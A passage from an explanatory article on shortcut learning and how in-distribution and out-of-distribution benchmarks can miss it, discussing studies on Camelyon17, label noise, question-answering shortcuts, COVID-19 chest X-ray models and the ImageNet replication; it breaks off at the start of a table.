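| Falling line | Training for ID accuracy conflicts with OOD accuracy |

They attribute the falling line to "misspecification", meaning that the training objective doesn't fit the goal. In work on benchmarks, the term means almost the opposite, and a misspecified test is one that fails to reveal such a mismatch.

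Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17 for their main experiment. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that the dataset's training images come from three hospitals and its test images from a fourth, so a model may do worse on the test images if it has learned artefacts of how the training hospitals stained their slides or collected their samples. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the dataset's creators had already trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinarily trained models.

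For a second group of models, they trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time and added a penalty for similarity:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h), with λ = 10.

h stands for the features that the fixed layers compute from an image, and gᵢ is one of the 24 copies. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features copy i responds to most strongly at that image. The sum runs over all pairs of copies and all training images. When two copies respond to the same features, their gradients point the same way and the product of the gradients is large, so the penalty pushes the copies to use different features. Repeating this for the same seeds and training lengths produced 24,000 more models.

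Among the ordinary models, longer training usually raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The ID scores covered a narrow range, and in some cases the trend was visible only in enlarged plots. The second group covered a much wider range and made the trend obvious. It also showed a rising part next to the falling one, which suggests that OOD accuracy improves up to a point and then declines as the model fits the training hospitals more closely.

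Teney and colleagues then reproduced the result of Wenzel and colleagues from their own data. They kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and put all ten original networks in a single plot, which showed a vertical line instead of the falling trends. The original networks differed so much in their overall OOD accuracy that pooling them hid the trend within each one. Teney and colleagues add that comparing many network designs doesn't solve the problem, because different designs can tend to learn much the same features.

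Almost every study that used Camelyon17 has found a different pattern. Miller and colleagues found a weak correlation, and Wenzel and colleagues found a vertical line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested 944 models of varied design and found accuracy on the line for each of two held-out hospitals. Each finding could be correct for the models tested. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat accuracy on the line as a fixed property of a dataset, though advice to choose benchmarks by it tends to do so.

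Developers would not normally train models like the penalised ones, because the method is designed to produce unusual models. These models show that OOD accuracy can be better while ID accuracy is worse, and that a developer who selects by ID score would discard such models. The trend among the ordinary models is better evidence about normal practice, but the effect on ID accuracy is small. Neither result identifies the features responsible. Stain colour is a plausible candidate, but another cause could produce the same falling line.

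Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets with standard networks and well-known training methods, without the penalty for similarity, and recorded ID and OOD scores after every pass through the data. Four of the five showed inverse correlations to some extent. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds, the task of separating waterbirds from landbirds, and on WildTime-arXiv, a dataset of research papers. On both, the ID and OOD scores peaked at different points in training. Teney and colleagues also found cases in other researchers' published results where OOD scores fell as ID scores rose, including three tests of natural language inference with severe shifts. In the same researchers' results for question answering, where the shifts were milder, the two scores rose together.

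### The part played by label noise

A shortcut that becomes unreliable in the test data does not always produce a falling line. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the line fell only when the model had also memorised wrong labels in the training data.

They first used a form of Colored MNIST in which a network decides whether a digit is less than five. They changed a share of the training labels at random, coloured the digits so that colour usually matched the resulting label, and trained each network until it made no errors on the training set. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when more were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

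The second experiment used satellite images, with a planted link between the geographic region and what the image shows. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models, varying the network, its width and the training settings. They used the original test set of the WILDS version as the OOD test. In one condition, they corrupted the training labels with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
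|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | Positive |
| Noisy | Complete | Negative |
| Noisy | Incomplete, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

The planted correlation was present in all three conditions, so it was not enough by itself to produce a negative relationship. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the correlation was necessary for a negative relationship in these datasets.

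Their theory explains how memorised noise can do this. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A few features carry the real signal, and the rest, called nuisance features, are irrelevant to the label. To fit a wrong label, the classifier has to put weight on nuisance features that happen to single out that example. These weights may do little harm on ID data, but if the nuisance features shift in a direction that works against the weights, many small errors add up.

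The theorem puts a number on this. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift works against those weights, σ how much the shift varies, and C the largest score that the classifier gives to any example it places in the positive class. Provided that C is at most τγk, an example that the classifier correctly placed in that class becomes an error after the shift with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

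Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the guaranteed error rate is about 46 percent for 20 nuisance features and above 99.9 percent for 100. More data does not necessarily help, because a larger training set with the same rate of wrong labels contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with linear classifiers, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy.

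These results make ID-OOD plots harder to interpret. A falling line may partly reflect memorised noise spread over many irrelevant features, rather than reliance on one shortcut. Memorised noise needs a different remedy, such as cleaner labels or earlier stopping.

A plot can also show a rising line despite a harmful shortcut when the labels are clean. In the worked example, the intended feature was right only 75 percent of the time, so the shortcut could correct some of its errors on the ID test. Suppose instead that the intended feature is right 95 percent of the time, while the shortcut is still right 90 percent of the time in training and 50 percent in the OOD test. A model that relies wholly on the shortcut, perhaps because it is easier to learn, now scores 90 percent on the ID test and 50 percent on the OOD test. A model that uses the intended feature scores 95 percent on both, so the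 plot shows a rising line. But the OOD test still exposes the shortcut, because the gap between the models is 45 points there and only 5 on the ID test. An evaluator who rejected this OOD test because it showed accuracy on the line would be discarding a useful test.

### Can a misspecified benchmark still predict deployment?

A defender of the existing benchmarks could accept all this and reply that they were never meant to catch every shortcut. If the shifts models meet in use seldom make a shortcut harmful, a test with similarly mild shifts will rank models correctly for most purposes. Miller and colleagues found rising lines on a range of real datasets, which supports this view. Mania and Sra, whose explanation Teney and colleagues summarise, attribute the lines to two properties: examples are about as likely to occur in one dataset as in the other, and a weaker model seldom gets right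 what a stronger model gets wrong. Where both properties hold for new data, the benchmark's ranking should carry over. Stanford HAI's article also says that the usual approach to benchmarks works well most of the time.

The worked example can show how rare harmful shifts would have to be for a shortcut to have higher average accuracy than the intended rule. Suppose a model will be used at many sites. At a share r of them, the shortcut reverses and q is 0.1. At the rest, q is 0.85. A model that relies only on the shortcut has an average accuracy of 0.85 − 0.75r, which is above the intended rule's 0.75 as long as r is less than about 13 percent. If the shortcut reverses at one site in twenty, the model that does best on the misspecified benchmark also has the higher average accuracy, about 81 percent, but it is wrong nine times out of ten at the sites where the shortcut reverses.

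The defence is a good one when errors do little harm and are spread evenly over users, because the average may then be what matters. It is much weaker when a failure at one site is serious, or when the same people bear the errors every time. It also depends on r being known to be small, which cannot be established from the benchmarks. They contain the shifts their designers happened to collect, and Teney and colleagues' results suggest that even in those, ID and OOD accuracy conflict more than the early plots showed. Nobody has yet measured how often shortcuts become harmful across a representative sample of deployments, so the claim that they rarely do remains a conjecture.

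In some applications, the harmful shift is a predictable result of how people will use the model. Stanford HAI describes a dataset of lung images in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the tube. If a hospital wants to find collapsed lungs that no doctor has yet noticed, those patients will not have tubes, and a model that relies on the tube will classify them all as healthy. Anyone who knows that treatment comes after diagnosis can predict this failure without surveying natural shifts. A benchmark of images from treated patients would rank models wrongly for this use, however many hospitals it covered.

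## Shortcuts that training and test data share

A shortcut can be just as reliable on test data from a new source, because people often build datasets for the same task in similar ways and the same accidental patterns can turn up in several of them. A model that learned such a pattern from one dataset can use it to score well on another. The best-documented examples come from question answering and medical imaging.

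### Ranking the same models twice

Štefánik and colleagues checked whether the models that do best on OOD tests also rely least on shortcuts. They studied extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly. They used ten models trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Five were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five.

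They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets that earlier studies had used as OOD tests: TriviaQA, AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions. For comparison, they also ranked the models by accuracy on SQuAD's own validation questions, an ID test.

They then ranked the models again by how much they relied on five shortcuts known from earlier research.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes |
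|---|---|
| Shared words | The answer contains words from the question |
| Distance to question words | The answer is close to words that also occur in the question |
| Keyword match | The answer shares rare words with the question |
| Answer length | The answer has a particular number of words |
| Entity match | The answer is the first person, place or other entity of the type the question asks for |

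The method for measuring reliance comes from *Think Twice* (2023), an earlier paper on question-answering models. For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and compared a model's accuracy on the two groups. If a model is right 90 percent of the time when the shortcut works and 81 percent when it doesn't, its reliance is 10 percent, because 81 is a tenth lower than 90. They ranked the models' overall reliance by averaging each model's ranks on the five shortcuts.

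### Comparing the rankings with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree by looking at every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose models A, B, C and D are listed from least to most reliant on shortcuts, and an OOD test ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, five keep their order and only B and C change places, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. A value near 0 means that about as many pairs are reversed as keep their order.

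Ten models form 45 pairs. The table compares each test's ranking with the reliance ranking, using pair counts calculated from the published ranks. The counts leave out tied pairs, for which the formula needs a small correction. The last column gives the average reliance of the model that ranked first on each test.

| Test data | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | τ | Reliance of the top model (percent) |
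|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 0.81 | 4.07 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 0.76 | 4.07 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 0.75 | 4.65 |
| SQuAD validation set (ID) | 37 | 6 | 0.70 | 3.61 and 4.07 (tie) |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 0.25 | 3.61 |
| NaturalQuestions | 24 | 20 | 0.09 | 4.65 |

Ranking models by NaturalQuestions accuracy is therefore almost useless for identifying which ones rely less on these shortcuts, and the ordinary ID test works much better. Averaging over all five OOD datasets didn't help either, giving a τ of 0.76, slightly below that of TriviaQA alone.

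A developer usually needs only the best model, and a dataset with a high τ may not identify it. SearchQA had a poor τ, but its top model, a version of ELECTRA-Large, was also the least reliant on shortcuts. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA, which had a good τ, and NaturalQuestions. Štefánik and colleagues report that choosing a model by either of those two datasets can increase average reliance on shortcuts by 23 percent, but the averages they publish are 4.65 and 3.61 percent, a difference of 29 percent.

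Most of that difference comes from the answer-length shortcut, on which T5-Large's reliance was 15.0 percent and ELECTRA-Large's was 11.0 percent. But T5-Large relied less than any other model on the distance to question words. Whether T5-Large is the worse choice depends on which of these shortcuts is more likely to fail in use.

### The same shortcuts in other datasets

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the OOD datasets contain SQuAD's shortcuts by training RoBERTa-Large, one of their less shortcut-reliant models, on each dataset separately. They then measured how much the new models relied on shortcuts, again using SQuAD's validation questions.

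| Training data | Average reliance on shortcuts (percent) |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 3.09 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 |

The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on three and four of the seven shortcuts examined, respectively. None of these models had been fine-tuned on SQuAD, so the most likely explanation is that the same shortcuts also improve accuracy on the other datasets. A SQuAD model could then use such a shortcut to gain accuracy on the OOD test, and its reliance on the shortcut would go undetected.

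*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) gives some independent support. Within both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, it compared subsets in which only one of three shortcuts worked: answer position, word matching or answer type. It measured how hard each subset was to learn by the number of bits needed to communicate the answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. The answer-position subset was the easiest to learn in both datasets, except for one model on SQuAD. Both datasets therefore contain examples that can teach a model this shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show how common those examples are in the full datasets.

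In the retraining experiment, the questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder in other ways. A model trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD may lose more accuracy on the harder questions because the material is unfamiliar. Some of the 15 percent could therefore be due to difficulty rather than reliance on shortcuts.

Datasets full of shortcuts also did not always make bad tests. The model trained on TriviaQA was among the most reliant on shortcuts, but TriviaQA had the highest τ as a test. SearchQA did badly as both training and test data, and AdversarialQA did well as both. NaturalQuestions was about as good as SQuAD for training but had the lowest τ. Shared shortcuts can explain how an OOD test misses a problem, but they do not explain which of these five tests missed one.

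Štefánik and colleagues considered dataset size, passage length and passage format as other possible explanations, and they suspect the format. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and those in NaturalQuestions contain references within the text. The score of a model trained on SQuAD may depend mostly on how well it handles these features, which its training did not prepare it for. The researchers did not test this hypothesis, which they could have done by, for example, removing the markers.

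### How much the comparison can support

The high values of τ may partly reflect model size. Five of the ten models are large, and they take the first five places in both the reliance ranking and the TriviaQA ranking. Pairs of one large and one smaller model therefore make up 25 of the 40 pairs on which the two rankings agree. Among the large models alone, TriviaQA puts six pairs in the same order as the reliance ranking and three in the opposite order, with one tie. Larger models may simply do better on both measures, in which case TriviaQA would be much less useful for choosing between two models of similar size.

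With only ten models, small differences in τ also mean little. TriviaQA's τ is 0.81 and the ID test's is 0.70 because TriviaQA puts three more pairs in the right order and two fewer in the wrong order. If two rankings of ten models were unrelated, τ would still vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The values for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are therefore compatible with no relationship, whereas the values of 0.70 and above are very unlikely to be due to chance.

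The comparison with the ID test is also slightly unfair to the OOD tests. The researchers used SQuAD's validation questions to measure both ID accuracy and reliance on shortcuts, so those two rankings depend on the same answers and share some random errors, which gives the ID test an advantage. Measuring reliance on shortcuts across several datasets would make the comparison fairer.

It is also unclear whether all ten models had the same training. The researchers meant to choose models trained only on SQuAD, and the study lists the original version as its dataset. But the names of the five downloaded models refer to SQuAD 2, a later version that adds questions with no answer in the passage. Models that have learned to leave some questions unanswered may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the shortcuts.

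Štefánik and colleagues name the small number of known shortcuts as their main limitation. They knew of seven for question answering, and only five were significant for most of their models. For natural language inference, the task that HANS tests, they found three in earlier work. A model could rank well on all the known shortcuts and still depend heavily on one that nobody has described.

Their conclusion that the choice of dataset matters holds despite these objections. The gap between SearchQA or NaturalQuestions and the other tests is at least ten pairs. Correcting for the ID test's advantage would not remove this gap, because three OOD datasets did well without that advantage. An evaluator who picks an OOD dataset because it is popular may get a ranking almost unrelated to the shortcuts already known for the task.

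OOD tests can still be useful. Three of the five in the study agreed with the reliance ranking at least as well as the ID test did. Even NaturalQuestions can measure how accurately a model answers that kind of question, which may be what a developer needs to know. The study also covered only one task, so it cannot show how often OOD tests miss shortcuts on other tasks.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

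In medicine, the usual OOD test is external validation, testing a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used it to examine models meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many researchers had proposed such models early in the pandemic and reported high accuracy. But the positive and negative training images often came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources would also separate the two classes.

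DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers had published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models. He and his colleagues therefore built a representative model and many variations on it. They tested these reconstructions, which may differ from the original systems.

They put together two datasets. One resembled the data used in the earlier papers, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from one hospital in the United States. The other was meant to be a fairer case, with all its images from the Valencia region of Spain. Its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals and its 96,270 negative images from just one.

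DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on unseen images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen positive image as more likely to show COVID-19 than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks' AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70, respectively, on the other one. They lost about half of their above-chance performance in the first case and three-fifths in the second. The researchers had expected the Valencia data to contain fewer shortcuts, but the networks trained on them also did badly on the other dataset.

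A drop of this size could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so model complexity did not explain the drop. The task itself might also have changed. Images chosen for publication may show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

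### How the researchers found the shortcuts

The drop in AUC did not show which features the networks had used, so DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, arrows, and laterality markers, which are letters that identify the left or right side of the body.

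The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. It changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. Because the real signs and the irrelevant features changed together, this result alone cannot show which the classifiers were using.

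Editing single features gave clearer evidence. In one example, the researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent for the negative image, but fell only from above 99.9 to about 99 percent for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect than the markers. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the estimate.

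These edits show that the markers and shoulder position influenced the networks, although neither has anything to do with COVID-19. They do not show how much each feature contributed to the internal AUC, or how often changing one would reverse a diagnosis.

*Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2021) independently reached a similar conclusion, that networks trained on combined datasets tend to learn where an X-ray came from instead of whether it shows the disease. Blanking out everything outside the lungs did not change the networks' performance or remove the bias. The area inside the lungs also contained clues to the source, so removing the visible markers would not have been enough.

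### Shortcuts that also work at the next hospital

External validation revealed a serious problem with the COVID-19 networks, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may have been partly due to shortcuts. A shortcut can raise an external score only if the network can detect the irrelevant feature in the new images and the feature is linked to the disease in the same direction as in the training data.

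To test whether networks can recognise such features in external data, the researchers trained some to predict a patient's sex and others to predict whether the X-ray beam passed through the body from front to back or back to front. Their AUCs on external data were all about 0.95 or higher. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both datasets, for example, a network could use sex as a shortcut and perform better on both.

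A feature that a network can recognise works as a shared shortcut only if it is linked to positive images in the same way in both datasets. The direction of the beam does not meet this condition. In the dataset modelled on earlier papers, front-to-back images made up 26 percent of the positive collection and 40 percent of the negative one. In the Valencia data, they made up 58 percent and 5 percent. The link reverses, so a network that relied on it would do worse on the external test. The position of the patient is a better candidate, because DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in position between positive and negative images carried over from one dataset to the other.

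They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the performance on external data came from shared shortcuts. Their evidence better supports the narrower warning that external validation alone may fail to detect a model that relies on shortcuts.

Later work shows that external validation can catch shortcuts that belong to one dataset. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Spanish chest X-rays from which they had removed the lungs. The networks still reached internal AUCs of at least 0.74 for five conditions, including pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs or other relevant region removed found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. On X-rays from an American hospital, the same networks scored between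 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what they had learned was of little use there. But networks trained only on the lungs also did poorly on the American images, scoring between 0.53 and 0.60, so the external test did not show which networks had learned from irrelevant parts of the image.

Researchers still sometimes validate a model externally without looking for specific shortcuts. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) used images from an independent hospital to test a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from viral pneumonia. The researchers acknowledge that they did not mask the areas outside the lungs or test the effect of markers and borders, and that they cannot rule out remaining shortcuts.

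Chest tubes, or drains, can reveal that a patient has a collapsed lung, and this shortcut probably works at many hospitals. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which one network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Other researchers found the same pattern in images from a second American collection.

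The use of chest drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs also appears in newer models that learn from X-rays together with written reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of these models, and five detected collapsed lungs better in images with drains. The sixth had done no better than guessing at this task in another test. The comparison may exaggerate the drain's effect, since patients without drains may have smaller collapses that are harder to see.

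The labels for drains are also imperfect. When Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from MedCLIP, one of the six models, its AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). But software had labelled the drains in images of patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images they inspected contained a drain it had missed. Such errors can make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

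In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) describe a model that an AI coding agent designed to depend less on chest drains, which a clinician suspected would act as a shortcut. On drain-free images from other hospitals, its AUC was higher than that of a model trained without this correction: 0.898 versus 0.701 in a Japanese hospital's data, and 0.963 versus 0.873 in VinDr-CXR, a public collection. The agent also added general training techniques that can improve a model in other ways, so the whole gain may not come from reducing the shortcut. Still, the uncorrected model scored poorly on drain-free images from Japan, and an overall score on external data could hide this weakness if many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had drains.

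DeGrave and his co-author Joseph Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. This would stop a model from using the hospital of origin as a perfect substitute for the diagnosis, but it would not remove the link between drains and collapsed lungs, which exists wherever doctors use drains to treat the condition.

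## What a lower score means and what an average hides

A model's score can fall on new data even when no shortcut is involved. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations, such as a change in the task, before they blamed shortcuts for their COVID-19 networks' lower scores. Evaluators who skip that step may wrongly blame a shortcut. The long search for the cause of one drop in accuracy on ImageNet illustrates how many other causes there can be.

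### The replication of ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and they might have unintentionally tuned their models to those photographs. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took candidates from the same website, Flickr, and asked paid online workers to pick the images that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

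Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, whereas tuning to the old images should have made later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. The most likely cause of the drop was therefore a difference between the two sets of images.

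To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same candidates.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

An evaluator with only the first set might report a serious failure to generalise, while an evaluator with only the last might report none.

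Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model in which difficulty alone produces this kind of drop. Each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill s, and it is right on an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. Its accuracy is then

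Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)).

If μ rises and σ stays the same, every classifier's accuracy falls and the ranking does not change. For example, if the rise in μ lowers the expression in the outer brackets by 0.34, a classifier that scored 82.9 percent would score about 73 percent, and one that scored 56.5 percent would score about 43 percent. In the study, the classifiers with those original scores got 72.2 and 44.0 percent on the new images. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It contains no features, and so no shortcuts, but it still reproduces both the drop and accuracy on the line.

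Images that are harder for classifiers need not be harder for people. In Recht and colleagues' parallel experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models. The models' drop in accuracy there seems to reflect a real weakness, but the scores do not show what it is.

### How the selection made the images harder

The new ImageNet images were selected to match the old ones in selection frequency, so that they would be no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had gone wrong because the frequencies were noisy estimates, based on about ten workers per image.

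They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and look rigged. Further flips would reveal the difference. Similarly, most Flickr candidates were less clear examples of their class than the ImageNet images, which had already passed a filter. A candidate that eight out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have got that result by chance than an ImageNet image with the same result.

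Engstrom and colleagues work out the effect for a simplified case in which the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. Matching with n workers per image then produces a new set in which a share n/(n + α + β) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29 percent of the new set resembles the unfiltered candidates.

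They then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the first experiment. Reweighting the new images by these measurements reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points, and a statistical correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the original 11.7 points therefore came from how Recht and colleagues had selected the images.

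This explains why the new set contains more hard images, but not what makes them hard. Some may be hard because they lack a familiar background, in which case a shortcut would still explain part of the drop. Ye and colleagues' estimate of a correlation shift between the two sets is consistent with that possibility, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much of it is due to a shortcut.

### Labelling rules and label errors

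Engstrom and colleagues point out that workers' criteria for judging images may have changed in the years between the two datasets, which could explain some of the remaining gap. The original images passed the old criteria when ImageNet was built and the new criteria when workers judged them again, but the new images passed only the new criteria. Models might then do better on the original images simply because those images match their labels more clearly.

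Another possible cause is that the usual score accepts only one label per image. If a photograph shows a desk and a lamp and its label is "desk", a model that answers "lamp" gets no credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 48 percent of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16 percent of the originals. Across 315 models, the gap between the two sets was roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring and 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted.

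The difference between 48 and 16 percent may be overstated, because the labels for the two sets come from separate relabelling projects. Anzaku and colleagues cite another team that examined 1,000 images from each set and estimated 34.4 and 30.0 percent. If the people who relabelled the new images accepted more labels per image, the extra labels would raise the scores on those images and shrink the gap. The true effect of multiple labels could therefore be much smaller. It also can't simply be added to the selection effect, because the two may overlap: workers may be less likely to pick an image with several prominent objects.

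*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an analysis of the mistakes that strong models still make on ImageNet, notes that relabelling projects have identified a set of images with no correct label. A model can get credit for one of these images only by giving the same wrong answer as the label.

### When the intended features are missing

A model cannot recognise an aeroplane by its wings if the photograph does not show them. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, studied such images in CIFAR-10 and three OOD test sets with the same ten classes. They trained ten copies of a network with different random seeds and measured how much the copies' combined prediction was spread over the classes. If p_j is the average probability that the copies give to class j, the measure is

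−Σ p_j log p_j,

averaged over the course of training. It is 0 when all the copies are certain of the same class, and about 2.3 when the average probability is equal for all ten classes. Şimşek and colleagues call it the confusion score.

The average confusion score was 0.36 on the ordinary test set and between 0.54 and 0.64 on the OOD sets, while the networks' accuracy fell from 83 percent to between 57 and 71 percent. Images with high confusion scores contributed most to the drop in accuracy. They included planes with neither wings nor tail in view, greyscale pictures and objects in unusual colours.

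When the networks confidently agreed on the wrong class, the likely cause was instead a wrong label or a cue that belongs to another class, such as the sea behind a plane, which the networks associate with ships. An evaluator looking for shortcuts could therefore start with errors that many networks make confidently. However, the causes of the two kinds of error overlap, because Şimşek and colleagues also found incidental cues in the high-confusion images, such as a white background that is common in several classes. If the intended features, such as a plane's wings, are missing from an image, a network has little besides the background to go by. Its use of the background in that image is weak evidence that it would rely on the background when the wings are visible.

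### Features that do not predict the label

A network can fail because of a feature that was never linked to the label, even when the intended features are visible and the labels are right. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Contamination* for a simple type of network and simplified data. Each input contains core features, which indicate the label, and background features, which vary independently of it. The background features take values between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the OOD test.

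The network has a layer of units that each output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, many units come to respond almost only to one class. An example changes a unit's weights only if it activates the unit, so examples of that class strengthen the unit's weights on everything they contain, including the background. Without the cut-off at zero, examples of the other class would push the background weights back by about the same amount.

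A small example, much simpler than the proof, shows why this matters. Let c be the core feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let b be the background. The network has two units,

u₁ = max(0, c + b) and u₂ = max(0, −c + b),

and chooses the first class if u₁ is larger and the second if u₂ is larger. In training, b is 0.5 for both classes. For an example of the first class, u₁ is 1.5 and u₂ is 0, so the answer is right. If b falls to −0.5, u₁ is only 0.5. If b falls to −1 or below, both units output 0 and the network cannot choose, although c has not changed.

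Whether this network has learned a shortcut depends on the definition. It meets the test-based definition from Geirhos and colleagues, because it fails when an incidental regularity changes. It does not meet a definition that requires exploiting a spurious correlation, because the background has no link to the label. Developers often try to remove a shortcut by balancing the backgrounds across classes, but that would not help here because the backgrounds are already balanced.

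Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in larger networks. They started with CLIP, an image model that handles unfamiliar data well, and trained new networks to reproduce its internal representations of the training images. The new networks performed about as well as CLIP on ID tests, but on OOD versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, since any that affect CLIP's representations should affect CLIP and the new networks similarly.

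That argument has a weakness, because the new networks saw CLIP's representations only for the training images. They could have learned to predict those representations through shortcuts, using cues that happen to accompany them in those images. A more direct experiment added red pixels, unrelated to the labels, around CIFAR-10 images. Pictures of what the trained network's units respond to then showed clear differences in colour. This suggests that deep networks pick up features that don't predict the label, but it does not measure how much accuracy they lose as a result.

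### How an average can hide a failure

An average can also hide a harmful shortcut. Suppose we test three models on 100 OOD images, 30 of which lack a cue that was reliable in training.

| Model | ID accuracy (percent) | Right answers on the 70 images with the cue | Right answers on the 30 images without it | OOD accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
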